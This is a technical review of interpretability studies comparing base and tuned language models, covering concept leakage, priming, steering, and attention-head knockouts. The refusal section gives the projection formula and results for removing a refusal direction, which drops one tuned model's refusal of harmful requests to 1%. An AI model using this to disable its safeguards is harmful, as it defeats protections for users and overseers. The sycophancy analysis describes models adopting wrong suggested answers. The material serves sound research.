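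In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a story. A second model then had to pick which of two stories was written with a given secret word. It did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion model. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, even when the largest models wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

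None of this explains why small models leaked so much in Köprü and colleagues' study. A possible reason is that their prompts add a whole event, such as an angry phone call, while Smilga's often add only a colour. A small model may continue describing the event instead of completing the phrase that follows it. Köprü and colleagues also let their models write up to 128 tokens and scored the first sentence, while Smilga's models stopped at ten tokens, so Köprü and colleagues' models had more room to return to the event.

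Some of the differences may be noise. On the original 109 prompts, Smilga's 3B model had the highest leak rate of the four sizes by one similarity measure (83%) and the lowest by the other (74%).

Repetition and variety also matter when comparing base and tuned models, because tuning can change both. Smilga did not test base models, partly because the small ones rarely gave meaningful answers.

### Repetition priming

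The main opposing evidence comes from *Automatic or Controlled?*, which concludes that tuning makes models less likely to reuse recent input. It adapts *repetition priming*, a psychology test that measures how much easier a word is to process the second time.

In the first experiment, models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, and the earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. The measure was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The priming effect was the increase in this difference from the noun's first appearance to its fourth. In the second experiment, models filled the gap in sentences such as "Greg looked down and realized he was missing his ___", with the target "ring". Each target completed four different sentences, and the measure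 was its log-probability.

| Pair | Classification, base | Classification, tuned | Completion, base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | +4.12 | +1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | +3.24 | +1.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | +3.71 | +1.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
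| Qwen 2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |

In the completion task, three earlier appearances made the target about 62 times as probable in the base Llama model and about 2.8 times as probable in the tuned one. Larger logits in the tuned model can't explain this difference, because they would make its changes bigger. The number of words in between didn't affect priming in the base models, but in most of the tuned models priming weakened as the gap grew. Human volunteers also benefited less from repetition after longer gaps, but it never made them perform worse.

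The study calls the base models' behaviour *automatic*, meaning the repeated word triggers it directly, and the tuned models' behaviour *controlled*, meaning it depends on evaluating the context. But most of the base models' priming effect in the classification task comes from the earlier answers in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Word: tiger, Answer: living", a text predictor only has to copy the answer. When the experimenters replaced the earlier answers with dots, priming in the base models fell to about +0.70, or 15% of the full effect. Priming became negative in seven of the eight tuned models.

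The experimenters also switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted priming. This lowered the base Llama model's priming effect from 6.89 to 2.62, but the tuned model's only from 2.05 to 1.97. The base model clearly relies on attention to the earlier lines, but it is less clear what the tuned model does instead. *Automatic or Controlled?* acknowledges that tuning may simply have taught models to avoid repetition. Only the tuned models received a chat template, so the format may also contribute to the difference.

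### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies tested the Llama 3 8B pair. Tuning raised its leak rate on BERTScore by 8.5 points and cut its priming effect in the classification task by 70%, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

The measurements are compatible because priming tests whether a word makes the same word or label more likely later, while leakage mostly tests whether it makes related words more likely. A model that has learned to be specific and avoid repeating itself would show less priming and more leakage, for example by answering "school bus driver" where another model might repeat "yellow". The tests also differ in distance, since the leakage test puts the concept in the sentence just before the question, and priming in the tuned models is strongest at short distances.

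The broad interpretation of the priming results is harder to reconcile with leakage. If tuned models generally judged whether earlier text was relevant, mentioning Henry's koalas should have little effect on what they write about Michael's dinner.

A combined experiment could test this by giving both models the same plain text, with "tiger" followed by some unrelated words, and measuring how much more probable "tiger" and "lion" have become. If tuning lowers the effect on "tiger" but raises it for "lion", repetition avoidance is the better explanation. If tuning lowers both, tuned models may make less use of earlier words, and the higher leak rates would need another explanation, such as more specific answers.

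### What the leak rate cannot distinguish

Leakage tests measure text, so they can't show which part of the model changed. Suppose that mentioning yellow moves the hidden state some distance along a concept direction for school buses, and that each unit of movement raises the log-odds of "school bus driver" over "librarian" by a fixed amount:

change in log-odds = movement × effect per unit

If the base model has a movement of 2 and an effect of 0.1 per unit, the log-odds rise by 0.2. Correlated output rows could be one source of the effect per unit. A tuned model could reach 0.4 through a stronger internal correlation, with a movement of 4 and the same effect per unit, or through a stronger readout, with the same movement and an effect of 0.2 per unit. The text would be the same in both cases. The same ambiguity applies to cultural associations, such as the one between Holi and Indian identity.

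To separate how far the concept moves the hidden states from how much each unit of movement affects the output, an experimenter needs to measure both on the leakage prompts. The experimenter measures the movement by comparing the hidden states with and without the concept. To measure the effect per unit, the experimenter pushes both models' states along the direction by the same amount, relative to how much each model's states normally vary, and records the change in log-odds. Comparing this change with the effect of random pushes guards against mistaking larger logits for a stronger effect of the direction. Using two equally specific jobs keeps the tuned model's preference for specific answers from affecting the result.

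*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) combined probes with a leakage test and found that concepts a model had been told to avoid could still be decoded from its hidden states and still influenced its text. The study did not compare matched base and tuned models.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model with its tuned version, but studies a different kind of influence. The experimenters inserted a wrong answer into multiple-choice prompts and measured how much individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B affected the model's choice. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, because some will rank highly partly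 by chance. Plotting the early heads' effects in the tuned model against those in the base model gives a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. A similar comparison on leakage prompts would show whether the same heads carry "yellow" to the answer in both models, and how much more they affect it after tuning.

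## Testing cause by adding a concept direction

A leak rate shows that one concept influenced the text about another, but not how. Steering gives more direct evidence of the mechanism, because the experimenter chooses how far to move the hidden states and then measures how the later layers respond. If the same shift changes only the tuned model's output, tuning has probably changed the readout.

The ideal test of an association would add the direction for one concept and measure another, for example by adding the direction for Holi and measuring the logit of "Indian". Hsu and colleagues tried this with loneliness and life satisfaction, but only in a tuned model. The studies that steered both base and tuned models tested only whether adding a concept's direction brings out that same concept. If it doesn't, adding the direction is unlikely to bring out an associated concept either.

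### The procedure

The experimenter computes a concept direction v at a given layer from two sets of prompts, such as requests for an explanation with an analogy and requests for a literal one. The experimenter then runs the model on a new prompt and replaces the hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + α v

where α is the strength. The later layers process h′ as if the model had computed it. At a strength of 1, the push is as long as the average difference between the two sets of prompts, and a negative strength pushes away from the concept.

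The result depends heavily on the layer where the direction is added and the strength used. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so trying five strengths at each gives 210 combinations, and the best of 210 noisy scores will usually be too high. The remedy is to use separate prompts for extracting the direction, for choosing the layer and strength, and for the final score.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb the output, so experimenters also add random vectors of the same length for comparison. This is an easy test to pass, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any direction the model uses. A direction for an unrelated concept, extracted in the same way, would be a tougher comparison.

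### Steering towards analogies

Xu took 1,000 topics, such as how bar codes work, from a collection of questions on Reddit forums, and used 600 to extract the directions, 100 to choose the layer and 300 for testing. The directions come from the last token of prompts like "Explain bar codes using an analogy" and "Explain bar codes technically". Xu then gave the models literal prompts, added the direction at every token position, and tried strengths from 0.5 to 2.

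The first version of the direction made Gemma-2-9B write "imagine imagine imagine" when added at high strengths. The direction overlapped with the output row for "Imagine", so adding it raised that token's logit directly. Xu subtracted the overlapping part, which shortened the direction by at most 5% and mostly fixed the problem.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy (A), fluency (F) and instruction-following (I), and the combined score is the harmonic mean:

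score = 3 / (1/A + 1/F + 1/I)

| Pair | Base, steered (100 prompts) | Tuned, steered (100 prompts) | Tuned, steered (300 test prompts) | Tuned, unsteered (300 test prompts) | KL divergence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 3.04 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 3.98 | 3.18 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.97 | 0.059 |
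| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.02 | 0.033 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.78 | 2.98 | 0.069 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 2.98 | 0.004 |

There is good evidence that the direction affects the use of analogies in tuned Gemma-2-9B. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogy grade from 3.22 to 2.41, while random vectors of the same length left the grade at about 3.22. Fifteen human raters also graded a sample of answers from three tuned models for analogy. They gave literal answers 1.32, steered answers 3.16, and answers to an explicit request for an analogy 3.80.

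All the base models contain an analogy direction, but Xu's main claim is that adding it affects the output only to the extent that the model has seen instruction data. According to Xu, Gemma 2 had no instruction data in pretraining, and its base models are "inert". Qwen 2.5 had some, and its base models respond almost like tuned ones. Llama falls in between.

### Does instruction data explain the scores?

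The ranking may mostly reflect how well each base model answers questions. The Gemma base models get grades of about 1.2 for following instructions, which caps their combined score at about 2.4. Xu replies that the Qwen base models can follow instructions, so their results separate the effect of the analogy direction from general ability. But exposure to instruction data would make Qwen better at following instructions, which would raise its combined score even if the analogy direction did nothing.

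To rule this out, we would need the base models' unsteered scores, which Xu doesn't give. The unsteered tuned models all scored around 3, because the judge gave even literal answers about 2.7 for analogy. So the steered Qwen-14B base model's score of 3.05 is about what a tuned model gets without steering. In Llama, steering added only 0.15 to the tuned model's score. Without that gain, the tuned model would still be about 0.6 ahead of the steered base model, so most of the gap between them isn't due to the analogy direction.

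The comparison between base and tuned models also comes from the 100 prompts that Xu used to choose the layers, not the 300 test prompts. This hardly matters for six of the tuned models, whose two scores differ by at most 0.17. But the tuned Qwen-14B scored 3.14 on the first set and 3.78 on the second, a difference far too large to be sampling noise. Xu may have used a weaker push when choosing the layer, which would matter because Qwen models kept improving up to the highest strength. With the test score, the gap between the base and tuned Qwen-14B grows from 0.09 to 0.73, about the same as Llama's 0.77. The base model might also improve with a stronger push, so 0.73 isn't reliable either. The Qwen-14B comparison was the most striking result in favour of Xu's explanation.

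Llama doesn't fit the explanation well. Xu lists its pretraining as pure next-token prediction with no instruction data, the same as Gemma's, yet its base model scored well above all three Gemma base models. Elsewhere Xu suggests that Llama's pretraining fell somewhere between Gemma's and Qwen's, but the only evidence for this is the steering result it is meant to explain. The match between the directions in Llama's base and tuned versions is also the weakest of the seven, not in the middle. The three Qwen base models differ by up to 0.48, although Alibaba trained them in much the same way. With only three families, even a perfect ranking could be due to architecture or some other difference.

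### What KL divergence can show

Xu treats the low KL divergence in the base Gemma-2-9B, at most 0.018, as a sign that the direction is not connected to the output. The divergence was even lower in the tuned Qwen-32B, at 0.004, but Xu concludes that the connection there already existed and steering only reinforced it. If a low value is consistent with both interpretations, we can't tell from the value alone whether the direction is connected to the output.

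The paper also describes the base Gemma models' KL divergence inconsistently. It calls the divergence low in the results but high in the discussion, where it says that the push reaches the output but produces noise. A low value suggests that the direction has little effect on the later layers, while a high value with no analogies would suggest that it affects them but produces incoherent output. The reported numbers support the description in the results.

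Larger logits and a longer concept direction in the tuned model could still explain part of the difference between 0.018 and 0.094. If the base model distinguishes less sharply between requests for an analogy and requests for a literal explanation, its direction is shorter, and the same strength gives it a weaker push. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, so a direction about 2.3 times as long would be enough to produce a fivefold difference.

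### A fairer score

A better comparison would use only the analogy grade from the existing answers and subtract each model's unsteered grade from its steered one. By this measure, steering raises the grade by 0.79 and 0.80 in the tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-14B, but by only 0.24 in Llama. Human graders would be better than the judge because they separated literal from steered answers much more clearly.

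A new experiment could avoid graded answers altogether. For each question, the experimenter writes two answers of similar length, one with an analogy and one without, and measures how much the model prefers the first:

D = log P(answer with analogy) − log P(literal answer)

The effect of steering is the change in D. To allow for larger logits, the experimenter divides this change by the standard deviation of the changes that random pushes of the same length produce. With invented numbers, and random pushes that average out to zero:

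| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| D without steering | −4.0 | −9.0 |
| D with steering | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Change in D | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation for random pushes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Normalised effect | 6 | 6 |

The raw change is five times as large in the tuned model, but so is the change from random pushes. Tuning would have made this model more sensitive in general, rather than to analogies in particular.

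Both models should get the same prompts and pushes of the same relative length. Because the answers are prewritten, the base model doesn't have to follow an instruction or stop at the right point. But one model may give both prewritten answers a very low probability, so it would still be worth having people grade some answers the models write themselves.

### Choosing between tools

An experiment is easier to score when the output is just a name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* uses prompts that list several tools, such as a weather service and a translator, followed by a user's request. The researchers averaged the hidden states for two example requests per tool, then subtracted one tool's average from a second tool's. Adding this difference at the last layer, only at the end of the prompt, should make the model call the second tool instead of the first.

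With five tools, they tested every ordered pair on requests that they had not used to compute the direction. The numbers are successful switches out of 60, where 12 is chance:

| Model | Base, α = 0.7 | Tuned, α = 0.7 | Base, α = 1 | Tuned, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12 | 20 | 13 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
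| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 59 | 58 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 55 | 45 | 58 |

Gemma 3 base models with at least 4 billion parameters respond to steering, though less than their tuned versions. Xu's models were Gemma 2, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the Gemma 3 results make it less plausible that pretraining without much instruction data generally leaves concept directions with no effect on behaviour.

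The gap between the base and tuned models depends on the strength of the push. In Gemma 3 27B, it shrinks from 11 switches to 2 as the strength rises from 0.7 to 1, partly because the tuned model can't exceed 60 switches. In a smaller test with 20 pairs at a strength of 0.5, the push changed the base Gemma 3 4B's choice 30% of the time and never changed the tuned version's. This may be because the base model was less sure of its original choice. Someone who tested only this strength would have concluded that tuning makes the direction less effective.

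In the test with 15 tools, the researchers also recorded which tool each model named without steering. The base Gemma 3 4B named the right one for 10 of 15 requests, and the tuned version for 14. On the requests each model got right, steering switched the base model's choice 26% of the time and the tuned model's 58%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 46% and 60%. The difference between base and tuned models therefore remains after excluding requests that the model couldn't handle without steering.

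### Why the tuned directions work better

This may be partly because the tuned models' directions point more towards the output rows of the tools' names. If we ignore the rescaling step, a push after the last layer changes the gap between two tools' logits by the dot product of the push and the difference between the tools' output rows. Doubling the cosine between these two vectors therefore doubles the effect, if their lengths stay the same. The average cosine was 0.12 in the tuned Gemma 3 4B and 0.07 in its base version, and 0.18 in the tuned Llama and 0.12 in its base version. Across the pairs of base and tuned models that the tool-calling study compared, tuning multiplied the average cosine by 1.5 to 1.9. All these cosines are small, but random vectors averaged only about 0.013.

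Better alignment doesn't fully predict the outcome of steering. In another test with 30 pairs and a more lenient scoring rule, steering switched both versions of Llama 77% of the time, even though the tuned version's direction is better aligned.

The researchers also split each direction into the part along the target tool's output row and the remainder. The first part is 7–17% of the direction's length and has almost no effect when added by itself. When scaled up to the direction's full length, it switched the tool in 93–100% of pairs in both base and tuned models. This is almost mathematically guaranteed so close to the output layer. The result shows that the output layer of both models can turn such an added vector into a tool name, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the readout.

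Adding a concept direction in the middle of the network is more informative than adding it at the last layer, because later layers still have to process it. In the tuned Gemma 3 4B, adding the direction about two thirds of the way through changed which tool the model chose in 97% of pairs. Removing the parts of the direction that lay along any listed tool's output row made no difference at that depth, but at the last layer it reduced the switches from 100% to zero. Tuned Llama and Qwen models gave similar results. The later layers must therefore convert the direction into a form that the output layer can use. Running the same comparison in the base models would show whether they can already do this conversion or learn it during tuning.

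### Features without an effect

The smallest model in the tool-calling study, Gemma 3 270M, seems to have internal structure that doesn't affect its behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found 77 features specific to particular tools in the base version and only 16 in the tuned version. Steering worked at chance level in both, and they conclude that the base version's features are statistical regularities with no causal influence.

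But without steering, both 270M models named the right tool for only one of the 15 requests, which is also no better than chance. A model this weak may be unable to use any information about tools, however it was trained. The result shows that counting features is a poor way to predict what a model will do, but it can't show that tuning connects features to behaviour, because the tuned model failed too.

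In larger models, the gap between the information in the hidden state and the output can depend on how the experimenter extracts the answer from the text. The base Gemma 3 4B named the right tool on 3% of requests from a public benchmark, while comparing its hidden state with the average hidden state for each tool identified the right one 75% of the time. A more lenient rule for extracting the tool's name from the same text raised the model's score from 3% to 26%. The gap isn't universal, because the base Qwen 3 4B named the right tool on 58% of a sample of 150 requests, or 80% when the prompt already contained the opening of the answer.

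### Moving directions between models

Xu and the tool-calling researchers steered each model with its own direction, so a weak effect in a base model could be due to a poor direction or a weak readout. In Xu's study, the two directions in a pair were dissimilar at the layers used for steering, with cosines from −0.11 to 0.46. Putting one model's direction into the other helps separate these explanations.

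Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with a direction for truth. They gave models statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", after four worked examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, and subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the direction should make a model call a false statement true, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Their measure for false statements is

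effect = (gap after − gap before) / (1 − gap before)

where the gap is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If steering moves the gap from −0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 1.4 / 1.6, or 0.88, where 1 would be a complete reversal. They computed the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test statements | Base direction in base model | Tuned direction in tuned model | Base direction in tuned model |
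|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction works as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own direction does. Given suitable worked examples, the base model also responds to the same direction almost as strongly as the tuned model, with an average effect of 0.74 compared with 0.78. Tuning therefore seems to have changed neither the truth direction nor its readout by much.

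However, the direction may represent the word the model is about to write rather than truth, because it comes from the token just before the model answers TRUE or FALSE. Reversing the labels in the worked examples, so that TRUE marks false statements, would distinguish the two. If adding the direction still made the model write TRUE, the direction would represent the word.

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests, then added it on harmless requests to see whether the model would refuse them. On harmful requests they removed it, using

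h′ = h − (r · h) r

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. They compared the base Llama with two tuned versions, one from Meta and one from the Tülu 3 project with supervised fine-tuning only. A response counts as a refusal if it opens with a phrase like "I can't".

| Model | Direction from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
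| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu | Tülu | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Meta | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Meta | Meta | 1% | 100% |
| Meta | Tülu | 36% | 98% |
| Meta | Base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to tuned models. This holds for Meta's model, but adding the base direction to the Tülu model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the direction from the Tülu model had no effect, so it can trigger refusals there even though the model doesn't normally rely on it.

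Tülu's model and Meta's both started from the base model, but they were tuned on different instruction data, and Meta's also went through additional training stages. Either the data or the additional stages could be responsible for the difference between the two models.

The base model refused 59% of harmless requests after the researchers added its own direction, so this direction could affect behaviour before any tuning. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who moved refusal directions from tuned models into base models and found that they worked there. If so, the base model's later layers can already turn the tuned model's direction into a refusal. The base model mostly lacks the step before, in which a harmful request moves the hidden states along that direction. For refusal, tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the link between the request and the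 direction more than the link between the direction and the refusal.

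## Testing cause by switching off attention heads

Steering shows how a model responds when an experimenter adds something to its hidden states, but not whether the model normally relies on what was added. For instance, adding the base model's refusal direction could trigger refusals in the Tülu model, which didn't normally rely on it. To find out what a model relies on, we have to remove something. Attention heads are convenient for this because they carry information from one word to another, and because a base model and its tuned version have the same heads in the same places.

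### Cutting one link

At each position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all positions k up to i

output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) × v(j) over all positions j up to i

Here v(j) is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state at position j. The model adds the output to the hidden state at position i.

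Suppose a prompt mentions Holi and later offers "the Indian person" as an option. At the word "Indian", a head might put a weight of 0.5 on "Holi", 0.3 on "festival" and 0.2 on "presenter". In an *edge knockout*, the experimenter sets the score for "Holi" to minus infinity, so its weight becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The head can still read the other words, and other heads can still read "Holi" from "Indian". If the model's choice then depends less on the match between Holi and the Indian person, this link carried part of the association. Switching off the whole head would be a cruder test, because the head may also do other things.

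### The Holi experiment

Floro and Benedetto built 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items, such as Holi and Feng Shui. The matching prompt in each pair offers the identity associated with the item, an unrelated identity, and "either". The mismatched prompt replaces the associated identity with a second unrelated one. The associated identity is randomly option (a) or (b), and "either" is always (c). The score for a prompt is

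S = log( P(c) / (P(a) + P(b)) )

and the effect of the matching identity is

effect = S(mismatched prompt) − S(matching prompt)

For example, suppose a model gives the Indian person 30%, the Cambodian person 10% and "either" 60%. The score is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. When another identity replaces the Indian person, the model gives each person 10% and "either" 80%, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The effect is 0.98, which means the odds of choosing a person over "either" are about 2.7 times as high when the Indian person is available. A general tendency to choose option (c) raises both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancels out.

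To find the heads responsible, Floro and Benedetto measured each head's attention from the identities to the item in the tuned models. They trained a classifier on these measurements to tell matching prompts from mismatched ones, and kept the few heads that it selected consistently. This left two or three heads per model, all between 20% and 38% of the way through the network. They then cut the link from the associated identity to the item in these heads, first in the tuned model and then in its base version.

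| Model | Effect, base | Effect, tuned | Change after the cut, base | Change after the cut, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 3.45 | −9.0% | −23.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.192 | 1.95 | −13.8% | −13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.049 | 0.98 | −14.5% | −16.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.103 | 0.91 | −17.4% | −12.3% |

Two controls suggest that the cut does more than disturb the model. Cutting the link from the *unrelated* identity raised the effect in the tuned models by 5–6%. Floro and Benedetto also cut the associated identity's link in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each tuned model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 trials reduced the effect as much as cutting the link in the selected heads did.

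They didn't run the random-head control on the base models, where they expected the small effects to make the control less sensitive. In base Mistral, switching off the selected heads reduced the effect by only 0.004. That reduction is statistically significant across the 66 items, but we don't know how often switching off random heads would produce one as large.

### Why this points to pretraining

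Tuning adjusts the weights of existing heads, so if a head links Holi to the Indian person in both the base and tuned versions of a model, the simplest explanation is that the link formed in pretraining. Floro and Benedetto also repeated their selection procedure on questions that asked directly which identity is associated with an item. In all four base models, the procedure selected every head they had found in the tuned version, plus one more in three of the models. This is strong evidence against the view that tuning creates the link.

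They also conclude that tuning amplifies the link, since the effect is 9 to 79 times as large in the tuned models. But the percentages in the table suggest that tuning did not amplify these heads in particular. If it had, switching them off would remove a larger share of the effect after tuning. That share rises clearly in Mistral and slightly in Llama, barely changes in Gemma and falls in Nemo. In Gemma, for instance, switching off the heads lowers the effect from 0.192 to 0.165 before tuning and from 1.95 to 1.69 after it. Both the full effect and the part that remains are about ten times as large after tuning, as we would expect if the tuned model simply had larger logits.

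### Can the base models use the answer letters?

The small effects in the base models might also mean that they can't express a choice as a letter. Floro and Benedetto's knowledge questions provide a check, because they use the same identities in the same positions, with "neither is particularly associated" as option (c). The table shows how often each model's most probable answer was the associated identity:

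| Model | Knowledge, base | Knowledge, tuned | Decision, base | Decision, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 85% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 89% | 59% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 94% | 93% | 48% | 71% |

The base models answer the knowledge questions about as well as the tuned models. A model that always picked (a) would get only about half of them right, so the base models can use the answer letters.

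But the base models' probabilities are nearly even across the options. On the knowledge questions, the matching identity has an effect of between 0.16 and 0.96 in the base models and between 4.6 and 12.3 in the tuned ones. The base models usually rank the associated identity first on these questions, but only by a small margin. On the decisions, their average scores are all between −0.85 and −0.52, and three equally probable options would give −0.69. A small effect on their decisions is therefore poor evidence that the association hardly influences them.

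We can allow for this by dividing each model's effect on decisions by its effect on knowledge questions:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 23% | 23% |

By this measure, tuning increases the association's effect in Mistral, increases it slightly in Gemma, and reduces it in Llama and Nemo. The huge increase in the raw effect disappears. The measure is imperfect because tuning may have changed how models answer knowledge questions for unrelated reasons. But a second comparison, which hardly depends on the size of the logits, gives a similar result. The average effect on decisions divided by its standard error is 5.0 to 8.1 in the base models and 5.3 to 7.0 in the tuned ones, so the effect was already as large before tuning, relative to how much it varies between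 cultural items.

Floro and Benedetto invert these ratios. The effect on knowledge questions is 3.3 to 6 times the effect on decisions in the base models and 3.5 to 5 times in the tuned ones. They describe this gap as models knowing more than they act on, and note that it exists before tuning, so tuning can't have created it.

### What tuning changed in the choices

Tuning made Gemma's choices follow the association less. The base version picks the associated identity in 59% of decisions, more than twice as often as the tuned version. In decisions where the model picks a person, the base version picks the associated one 76% of the time and the tuned version 57.5%, which is not significantly better than chance.

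This is compatible with the larger raw effect, because the choice also depends on how much the model already favours "either". On mismatched prompts, tuning raises Gemma's average score from −0.66 to 2.75. The associated identity lowers the tuned model's score by 1.95, to 0.81, so "either" is still more probable than the two people combined. Tuning moves Mistral even further towards "either", from −0.52 to 6.43. Llama's score hardly changes, and Nemo's moves slightly towards picking a person.

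Developers may well have trained Gemma and Mistral to avoid choosing people by ethnicity, though the experiment doesn't show this. Counting how often a model picks the associated identity mixes two changes, one in the association's influence and one in the model's default answer. An experimenter who looked only at Llama and Nemo would conclude that tuning makes models act on cultural associations, while one who looked only at Gemma would conclude the opposite.

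### The part that survives the cut

Switching off the selected heads leaves 77% to 91% of the effect in place, so we know little about how most of the effect arises. Floro and Benedetto selected heads by where they attend, which can miss a head that spreads its attention widely but still writes useful information. Later layers may also compensate for the missing heads. In an exploratory test on three tuned models, Floro and Benedetto switched off some feed-forward neurons as well. This weakened the preference for the associated person over the unrelated one 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching off the heads alone. If tuning did change how the association affects decisions, the change could be in parts of the network that nobody has identified.

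Switching off the same heads also lowered the effect on knowledge questions, by 19–42% in the base models and 5–31% in the tuned ones. Relative to the reduction on decisions, this reduction was smaller after tuning in all four families. Floro and Benedetto suggest that tuning shifts the heads from retrieving the association towards using it in a decision. But in Gemma and Nemo, the heads' share of the decision effect didn't rise. Their share of the knowledge effect fell faster, which could mean that tuning gave the models other ways to answer knowledge questions.

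They also tried strengthening the link instead of cutting it:

new output = output after the cut + α × (normal output − output after the cut)

An α of 0 is the cut, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 3 triples the link's contribution. They then let the models answer the benchmark's original questions, and recorded the change in how often each one picked the associated identity, in percentage points:

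| Model | Cut (α = 0), base | Cut (α = 0), tuned | Tripled (α = 3), base | Tripled (α = 3), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +2.2 | −4.5 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −5.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.6 | −3.5 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

Strengthening the link changes the tuned models' answers a little and the base models' hardly at all. This is the study's best evidence that the link affects behaviour more after tuning. Larger logits alone wouldn't produce this difference, because they don't change which answer ranks first. But the changes are small, Floro and Benedetto give no margins of error for them, and cutting the link affects the base Gemma more than the tuned one.

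### Agreeing with a wrong opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* contains a better test of whether tuning strengthens particular heads, although it studies an opinion stated in the prompt and not an association from pretraining. The experimenters took science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly, and added a wrong answer that makes it switch. They then patched one head at a time, copying its output at the end of the prompt from the run without the wrong answer. The effect of a head is

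effect = (gap after patching − gap with the wrong answer) / (gap without it − gap with it)

where the gap is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. If the wrong answer lowers the gap from 4 to −2, and patching one head raises it to −1.4, the head's effect is 0.6 / 6, or 0.1. Multiplying all the logits by ten would leave this figure at 0.1, so sharper outputs can't inflate it.

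A control separates heads that transmit the suggestion from heads that only retrieve an answer. In the control, the prompt contains no suggestion, and the experimenters swap the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. Heads after layer 16 matter in both versions, but some heads before layer 16 matter only when the prompt contains a suggestion. Patching the four strongest of these early heads in the tuned model reduced how often it adopted the wrong answer from 100% of questions to 13.5%.

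In an appendix, the experimenters compare the tuned model with its base version:

| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both models' top tens | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the models' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |
| Slope of tuned effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

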